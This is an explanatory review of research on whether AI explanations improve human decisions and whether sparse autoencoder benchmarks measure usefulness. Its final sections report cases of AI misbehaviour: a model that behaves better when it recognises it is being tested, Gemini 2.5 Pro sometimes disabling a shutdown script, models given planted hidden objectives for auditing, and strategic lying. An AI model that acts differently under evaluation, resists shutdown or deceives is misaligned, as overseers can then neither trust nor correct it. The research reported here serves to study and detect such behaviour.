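Several earlier studies reported that explanations help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of them the AI system was much more accurate than the people it advised. In a study by Lai and Tan, people identified deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the system was right 87.0% of the time. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people follow the system more often will improve their accuracy. Even random highlights did so in Hullman and colleagues' reanalysis of a deceptive-review task.

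Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. The system was right on 84% of 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, which participants classified as positive or negative. It was right on 65% of 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, where people had scored 67% in a preliminary study. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, so copying the system would not earn it.

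Some participants worked alone. Others saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the law questions, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, which was also higher than the system's own score. Adding LIME's explanation of the recommendation gave 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation raised scores significantly above those with just the recommendation and confidence.

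These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the system judges 84 of 100 reviews correctly, and people already accept nearly all of its correct recommendations. If an explanation persuades them to accept one more correct recommendation and one more wrong one, their score stays the same, but they catch one fewer of the system's 16 mistakes.

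The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, people who saw its explanations scored 5 points higher than those who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of its mistakes on this task, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the system less.

They also tried to discourage blind trust by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the system's confidence was below its median. People then followed its uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

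The phrases chosen by a researcher didn't help people's decisions more than LIME's did, though people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these phrases, with phrases for both answers highlighted when the system's confidence was low, found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The researcher chose phrases to support an answer, not to show what the system had relied on, so the result says little about whether more faithful explanations would help. But it is another reason not to choose explanations by how much people like them. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should inform people rather than convince them.

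### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Crowd workers reading beer reviews may not behave like professionals doing their own job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model gave each order a risk score, and the analysts reviewed the uncertain cases with mid-range scores.

The analysts first judged orders from their details alone, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. They then judged other orders with the risk score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they made the order look more suspicious and in green if they made it look less suspicious. The attributions came from LIME, from a version of SHAP for decision trees, or from TreeInterpreter, another method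 for tree-based models.

With the order details alone, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time. Showing them the score made them faster but reduced their accuracy to 51.0%, about the same as chance. Adding explanations raised it to between 56.5% and 59.7%. Someone choosing a system based on these figures might conclude that a lender or retailer that shows a risk score should also explain it.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). They used the same retailer, model and analysts, but with orders the analysts had not seen. They made the following changes to bring the experiment closer to the analysts' real work.

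| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Choices | approve or decline | approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | accuracy and error rates | revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Explanations | three methods | the same three, plus random and irrelevant features |
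| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each order | only about explanations | comparable in every condition |
| Interviews with analysts | no | yes |

The new measure of correctness accounts for the size of each order and the different costs of mistakes. Approving a legitimate order for $100 counts as $400, because the retailer can expect the customer to spend another $300 in future. If an analyst declines the order, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, so the expected loss is $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent order for $100 costs $300, since the retailer loses the goods, refunds the card's owner, and may attract more fraud or penalties from card companies. Write L for the value of legitimate orders that the analysts declined, F for the value of fraudulent orders they approved, and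 T for the value of all legitimate orders. The share of possible revenue lost is then

(0.8L + 3F) / 4T.

The paper's printed formula gives missed fraud a negative sign, which must be a mistake, because approving fraud would then reduce the loss. The analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague. The calculation treats the colleague's decision as always correct but adds 600 seconds to the decision time.

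| Information shown | First accuracy | First time (s) | Second accuracy | Second revenue lost | Second time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
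| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the risk score made the analysts both faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. They declined fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of fraud, and missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate order. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when only 15% of orders are fraudulent. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But that analyst would lose about 13% of possible revenue if fraudulent and legitimate orders were of similar size.

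Compared with the score alone, explanations did not significantly improve revenue, accuracy or the number of orders passed to a colleague. Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. Explanations that named random or irrelevant features led to much the same losses as the real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

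The new measure alone doesn't explain the different conclusions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also reported accuracy, the old measure, and the apparent benefit disappeared there too. Explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone in the first experiment, but changed it by between −1.3 and 1.0 points in the second.

The most likely reason is that the benefit was never reliable. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The artificial mix of orders may also have distorted the first experiment. Half the orders were fraudulent, and analysts used to seeing mostly legitimate ones missed at least 64% of the fraud in every condition. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

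The second experiment also has weaknesses. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders (15% of 500), so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The analysts saw SHAP first and the random and irrelevant explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists. Much of the time saved by the score also depends on the 600-second assumption. With the score, the analysts passed on 2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved if the averages include the full penalty.

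Still, the second experiment is the better guide for the retailer, because it measured what the retailer cares about, on orders like those it receives. In interviews, the analysts asked for two things that a list of attributions doesn't provide. They wanted to see how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and they wanted the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant information was easier to find.

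### Faults that people were not told to look for

The credit officer has to decide whether to overrule a single prediction, while an auditor or developer wants to know whether the model as a whole relies on evidence it shouldn't. Auditors and developers often don't know what that evidence might be.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, first checked whether attributions could reveal such a fault. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network could then classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. Attributions correctly marked the background as important.

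They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the network's answers and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. With either gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating fell from 4 for a sound network to 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the faulty network did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

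This result is more encouraging than it first appears, because two of the methods were associated with lower ratings. But every tester saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps caused the difference. Testers more firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, but mainly because they could see the networks giving the wrong breed rather than because of the heatmaps.

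*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study, with 200 participants, that added a group who saw no explanations. The researchers told only some participants that the network might rely on spurious evidence, and the others had to notice it themselves. The study tested SmoothGrad and two other methods. One shows the training images that most influenced an answer. The other, TCAV, measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images.

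| Explanation | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are median ratings on the same scale. Explanations made people who had not been warned somewhat more cautious about the faulty network, but only people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected it. TCAV tests a suspicion the user already has, much like the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

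An example from the same paper shows why an unknown fault is hard to find. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every image from one age group. A developer can see the tag highlighted only if they happen to look at an X-ray that has it. Even then, the heatmap could mislead them, because attributions also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. When the spurious evidence was a blurred background, attributions were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

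*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues, in the words of its subtitle, that some explanations "May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal these correlations. A high score would mean that the explanations contain a clue to the correlation, but the 2020 experiment suggests that people can see such a clue and still recommend the model.

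These results are not too discouraging for an auditor checking for gender discrimination, because the auditor knows which feature to test. They are much more discouraging for a developer who hopes to find unexpected faults by browsing through explanations.

### When explanations have helped

Some of the best-known successes come from medicine. In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used recorded data from operations to predict when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. Their predictions improved when they saw a model's risk estimate with a SHAP explanation. Bansal and colleagues report that they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with this help, while the model scored 0.81 by itself, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the anaesthetists never saw the estimate without the explanation. The estimate alone might have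 helped them just as much.

The explanation's role is clearer in a case that Bansal and colleagues mention. Doctors examined a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and was simple enough to show the effect of each feature for all patients. They saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, and suspected that it had learned a spurious pattern. Unlike the participants who failed to reject a faulty dog classifier, the doctors had medical knowledge that contradicted the pattern and an explanation that showed it as a general rule.

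Experts can also help by correcting the model's inputs. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues include in their analysis, physical therapists reviewed an AI system's analysis of each patient and gave it feedback on individual features. The system's new assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for therapists alone. The therapists corrected the parts they understood and left the rest to the system, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust its final answer.

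Fok and Weld think an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets someone verify the AI's answer. They argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so they doubt that better explanation methods will help much. The fraud experiments fit this view. A senior analyst can phone the customer to check whether someone stole a credit card, which a list of six features can't establish. The comments that Bansal and colleagues' participants wrote about their strategies also fit. The researchers examined comments from roughly 330 people who had seen explanations. Only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

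The pneumonia case fits less well, and supports Hullman and colleagues' objection that requiring verification is too strict. The doctors could recognise a bad rule even though they could not verify whether any particular patient would die.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging someone's reliance on an AI system by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Following advice that turned out to be wrong is a mistake by the first standard, but it can be appropriate by the second. For example, if a model is right for 90% of similar patients and the doctor for 70%, it is reasonable for the doctor to follow the model, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Telling the doctor both accuracy figures might encourage this strategy as effectively as any explanation.

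When people see the AI's recommendation may also matter. In every AI condition of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people saw the recommendation before they had made up their minds, which makes it hard to think independently. The researchers suggest asking for the person's own answer first, or explaining only when the AI disagrees. Either could help a credit officer notice a bad prediction, but the officer would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

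None of these experiments tested explanations written by a language model. The closest were the written arguments for answers to the law questions, which made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so it could easily make this problem worse. But a language model could also give people something to check, such as the exact line in a patient's record that supports a diagnosis. Fok and Weld's argument suggests that this kind of explanation is the most likely to help.

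The meta-analysis can't settle the question because it only covers studies up to June 2023. Its yearly averages show some progress. Combinations of people and AI scored −0.56 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023, compared with the better of the two working alone, though the 2023 figure could be due to chance. But AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and combinations did worst when the AI was better at the task than the person. On such tasks, the AI is usually right when the two disagree, so an explanation has to help people recognise the rare cases where it is wrong.

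## Do sparse autoencoder scores predict usefulness?

A lender that wants to know which ideas in applicants' letters influence its language model might try a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers have trained hundreds of SAEs for public models, and the lender would probably pick one with good scores. But most of these scores don't involve a user or a decision, and SAEs have often done worse than much simpler tools on the same tasks.

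### Training a sparse autoencoder

Call x the list of numbers that one layer of a language model produces for one word. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many SAE researchers study, the list has 2,304 numbers, and an SAE for it might have 73,728 units. The SAE computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

where h records how active each unit is and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line, called the encoder, determines what activates each unit. The second, the decoder, rebuilds x from the active units. Each unit has its own fixed list of 2,304 numbers, called its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the unit's activity and adds up the results.

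Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average, over a large amount of text, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its reconstruction. The second is λ times the total activity of all the units, which discourages the SAE from using many units at once. Suppose the reconstruction is off by 1 in a direction that only one unit can correct. If that unit has activity a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.5 the unit's activity will be 0.75, and with λ = 2 or more the unit stays off. Many newer designs replace this penalty with a direct limit on the number of active units. TopK, for example, keeps only the K most active units for each word.

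Researchers hope that an SAE's units will match concepts because they think a network gives each concept its own direction, which lets it store many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Any one passage involves only a few of these concepts, so an SAE that can use only a few units at a time should reconstruct the activations best if its units point in the same directions as the concepts.

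### Why reconstruction became the measure of progress

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's units against it. They can easily measure reconstruction. A common score is the explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E x‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. An SAE reconstructs better if it can use more units at once, so researchers compare designs that use the same number. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, report that this comparison guided most improvements to SAEs, while results on whether people could interpret the units were often inconclusive.

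Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could score perfectly on this measure by reconstructing everything with one active unit at a time, which would tell people nothing about the model. Limiting the number of active units can also distort concepts. A text about a pig should activate a unit for pigs and a unit for mammals, but the SAE can activate one fewer unit if the pig unit represents both concepts and the mammal unit comes to mean "mammals except pigs". Similarly, an auditor who searched letters with a unit labelled "debt" might miss every letter about medical debt.

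Two SAEs can also reconstruct almost equally well but differ in usefulness. In experiments on artificial data, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs to preserve the information needed for a chosen group of tasks. These SAEs distorted that information 25% less than ordinary SAEs, with almost the same reconstruction error (0.067 against 0.069).

### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing, in which a small classifier reads a model's internal activity and answers a yes-or-no question about the text. The questions, drawn from 113 datasets, included whether a name belonged to a basketball player and whether a headline had appeared on the front page.

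An ordinary probe uses all the numbers that a layer produces at the last word. An SAE probe uses only the units, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. To compare the two fairly, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier for each dataset and kept the one that did best on a validation set. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the chosen classifier did better on new examples. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly.

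SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the researchers used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAEs might have been more helpful under these difficult conditions, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful units has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts.

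For example, one unit's activation could be used to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64. The unit responded to the English phrase but not to the French one, so it had not learned the concept of a living room. Its automatically written label, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this difference.

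Several apparent advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with stronger baselines. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, an SAE unit that responded to punctuation could often identify the ChatGPT texts, which led the researchers to discover that more of those texts ended in a full stop. But they could also find this flaw in the dataset by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe. In another test, SAE probes that used every word of a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last word on 19.6% of datasets. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every word.

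Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that probing is itself a proxy, and that even an SAE with exactly the right concepts might have only a small advantage in probing.

### Recognising new kinds of harmful request

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting when someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on requests from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying, and the final test used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The researchers also created requests that only looked harmful, such as asking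 the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

The researchers expected SAE probes to handle unfamiliar requests better than ordinary linear probes, but the SAE probes did worse. The linear probes, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, scored 0.999 on the new requests, on the same scale as before. A probe that used a single SAE unit could not fit even the training data. With about 20 units, the SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

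Part of the reason is that the SAEs discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the probe's score dropped by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones. A reconstruction can look accurate on average and still omit information needed for a particular task.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An early SAE probe relied on a unit that responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless requests included questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the linear probes benefited too. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, though they think the method Kantamneni and colleagues used might have revealed it.

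In 2025 the team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because other groups had found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's output and removing dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but thought the field had invested too much in them. They also became less sure that their own test was fair, because even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe if "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few simple concepts.

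The DeepMind team later wrote that it made much slower progress in 2024 than it could have, because it tracked reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on tasks. Its new designs had lower reconstruction errors, but the researchers couldn't tell what that would allow anyone to do.

### Autoencoders with random parts

An SAE might find a model's real concepts even if simpler tools are better at these tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether high scores are evidence that an SAE has found them.

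The researchers first created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs were set up to match the data, with exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

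The SAEs found almost only the most common features. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can score respectably while missing nearly all the rare ones. That would be a serious problem for an auditor, who may care most about something few letters mention, such as a disability.

The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models but prevented some parts from learning properly. In one version, each unit's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. If high scores show that an SAE has learned the model's concepts, this version should score much worse than a fully trained one.

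| Score | What it measures | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | whether a description of a unit predicts which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | whether a single unit can identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | whether changing units alters one fact without altering others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

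For the interpretability score, a language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a unit and describes what they have in common. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the unit. For the editing score, the researchers copy some units' activity from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's answers now place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French.

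The restricted SAEs were not really random, so these results are weaker evidence against the scores than they first appear. The SAEs' directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started, and their encoders were unrestricted. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Fixing the encoder instead gave similar figures, and only about 30% of that version's units had interpretability scores above 0.7. These scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one with a truly random part.

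In a comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with completely random directions scored 0.70 on probing, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly found that some saliency maps hardly changed when they randomised the network.

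The artificial data may also be a poor guide to real models. Its features occur independently, while real concepts often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this would only make the problem harder, but real concepts could be easier to separate if they are sparser than the artificial features. The artificial data had 20 active features for every 100 numbers, while the SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 active units for 2,304 numbers, or at most 14 per 100. The results also depend heavily on the SAE's design. When every artificial feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

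### An audit of SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues created SAEBench so that researchers would stop relying on reconstruction alone. Its eight scores include the interpretability, probing and editing scores that Korznikov and colleagues used. Karvonen's team tested it by training more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design learns broad and specific concepts at the same time. It reconstructed slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight scores, most of which measure whether an SAE keeps different concepts apart. Making the SAEs larger improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at keeping concepts apart.

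The oldest design was the worst at reconstruction and also did worse than others on five of the eight scores. Reconstruction therefore seems to have been a rough guide when designs differed greatly, and a poorer one among later designs that researchers had developed to reconstruct better. This fits Goodhart's law only if the other scores are reliable.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), written by a SAEBench author, concludes that researchers should stop using two of the benchmark's scores. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the autoencoder units most associated with gender. The second, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the units associated with one profession harms the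 classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others.

When Chanin switched off 500 units, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. The bias score also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of ten units. Chanin then built a perfect SAE for artificial data with known features. Its bias score was lower than those of 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. With 500 units switched off, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to get lower bias scores.

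This weakens the case for Matryoshka, since these were two of the five scores on which it came first. Kantamneni and colleagues' results and the DeepMind experiment don't depend on either score, so they remain evidence against using reconstruction to measure usefulness.

Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random choices. If the five results have a standard deviation of s, two single runs have to differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the usual 95% level.

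| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one unit | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one unit | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Bias removal, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, Korznikov and colleagues' probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 are too close to tell apart with single runs of their five-dataset test. Their interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 differ by more than the margin, so full training probably makes units slightly easier to describe.

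Choosing between similar SAEs is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and found that only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the rest were two versions of probing on 113 datasets and the editing score. On many of the other 27 measurements, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A developer who trained each variant once and picked the highest score would often be choosing at random.

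Chanin considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable of the tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports this score and the editing score, each averaged over five training runs, which makes small differences easier to trust. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good scores don't guarantee reproducible units. Chanin cites earlier research in which only about 30% of the units reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE from a different random start. A lender that based an audit on one unit might not find it in the next SAE.

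### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, someone specifies a concept in advance, such as harmful intent, and then tries to detect it or make the model express it. Simpler methods have an advantage on these tasks because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activity, and because asking for a concept in the prompt works well with language models trained to follow instructions.

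Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one study they describe, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines to learn what makes people click. They selected the units that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. A lender could use it to find out which ideas in applicants' letters are associated with refusals.

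Another study examined a language model's internal activity as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active when the model finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers then changed the model's activity to confirm this. A probe has to be trained for a concept chosen in advance, and few people would have thought to choose "rabbit" at that point in the poem.

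An unreliable unit also does less harm in this kind of work. If a researcher gets the idea from a unit that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can check it by labeling the headlines directly. The result would then depend on those labels, so it wouldn't matter if the unit had missed half of the protest headlines. But a developer who used the same unit as a detector would miss those headlines.

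This is a persuasive explanation of why SAEs did badly in some studies and well in others, but Peng and colleagues devised it after seeing many of the results. Simpler methods can also lead to discoveries, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed with the full stops. An SAE has the advantage of offering many separate candidates, while an ordinary probe combines everything it has learned into one score.

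Korznikov and colleagues' results matter less when a researcher only needs ideas to check. Units with nearly random directions might still supply a useful list of ideas to someone studying headlines. But someone who wants to know how a model plans a rhyme needs units that correspond to something the model uses. A good interpretability score can't establish that, so the researchers in the rhyming study had to intervene in the model to find out.

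Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider known concepts more important than unknown ones. An auditor checking for gender discrimination already knows which concept to look for, so should probably use a simpler method. A developer who suspects something is wrong but doesn't know what has more reason to try an SAE.

### Results from the second half of 2026

Some newer results support this division. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. For structures biologists had already labelled, ordinary probes did better than the best single SAE unit, scoring 0.85 against 0.73 on helices and 0.82 against 0.51 on strands, two common shapes. But a companion study found units for features missing from a standard protein database, including a pattern in a type of enzyme.

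SAEs have also beaten simpler methods at matching mathematical statements written in one computer proof language with their equivalents in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), SAE units improved the matching score over the model's original activity by 0.034, 0.141 and 0.303 for three pairs of languages. They also did better than comparing the text directly. The advantage disappeared on ordinary program code, where comparing the text directly worked better in all seven programming languages. SAEs may be more useful when equivalent statements look very different.

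The most relevant result for auditors comes from *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The researchers gave two language models three hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. They then trained SAEs on the part of each model's activity that was not explained by features shared with other models. They ranked the SAE units by how much more active each was on texts related to the objective than on control texts. The unit for the hidden objective ranked first in all six runs, each of which used a different combination of model and random start.

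The auditors clearly succeeded at finding a planted concept, but they had an unusual advantage. They already had texts in which the model pursued its objective, and anyone who read those texts would have seen the name of the dessert. A harder test would give auditors only the model, with no hint about when it misbehaves.

Many researchers now use auditing games to measure how much a tool helps someone find a hidden behaviour in a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results can vary significantly with how the researchers trained the model to have the behaviour. It also says nobody yet knows whether a tool that helps find planted behaviour will help find behaviour a model picked up by itself.

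## Do task-based tests avoid the same problem?

Researchers test auditing tools on secrets they planted in a model, because they can't score an auditor on faults that nobody knows about. A planted secret is therefore a proxy for a real one, just as a crowd worker judging hotel reviews is a proxy for a credit officer judging loans.

So task-based tests are also subject to Goodhart's law. Their advantage is that people can say what success would be worth. A lender knows why it wants an auditor to find hidden discrimination, but few people could say what the lender gains when an SAE reconstructs a model's activity slightly better.

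### The case for proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, partly because of its experience with SAEs. The team now asks researchers to start from a goal, which it calls a North Star, and to choose a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. A task is good enough if succeeding at it would convince the researcher that they had moved closer to the goal.

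Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour its developers don't want) had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

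The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, and the task was to suppress this behaviour in one current model. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only after those fail.

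They followed this advice with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

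The Sonnet example also shows that a task-based test can mislead. Anyone who trusted its score of 0% would have thought the model safer than it was. The 8% is uncertain too, because subtracting the direction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely here, but they say ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

### A lie detector that catches only admissions

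Nanda and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to their own proposal. They imagine a lie detector that catches a model lying only when the model explicitly admits it, for example by writing "I should lie now". This detector would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and for 95 of them the model's reasoning includes a statement that it will lie. A detector that searches for such statements would catch 95%. A better detector, which responds to signs of deception in the model's internal activity, might catch only 85%. Researchers who chose by score would pick the worse detector, and they would discover their mistake only when they encountered a model that lied without including such statements in its reasoning.

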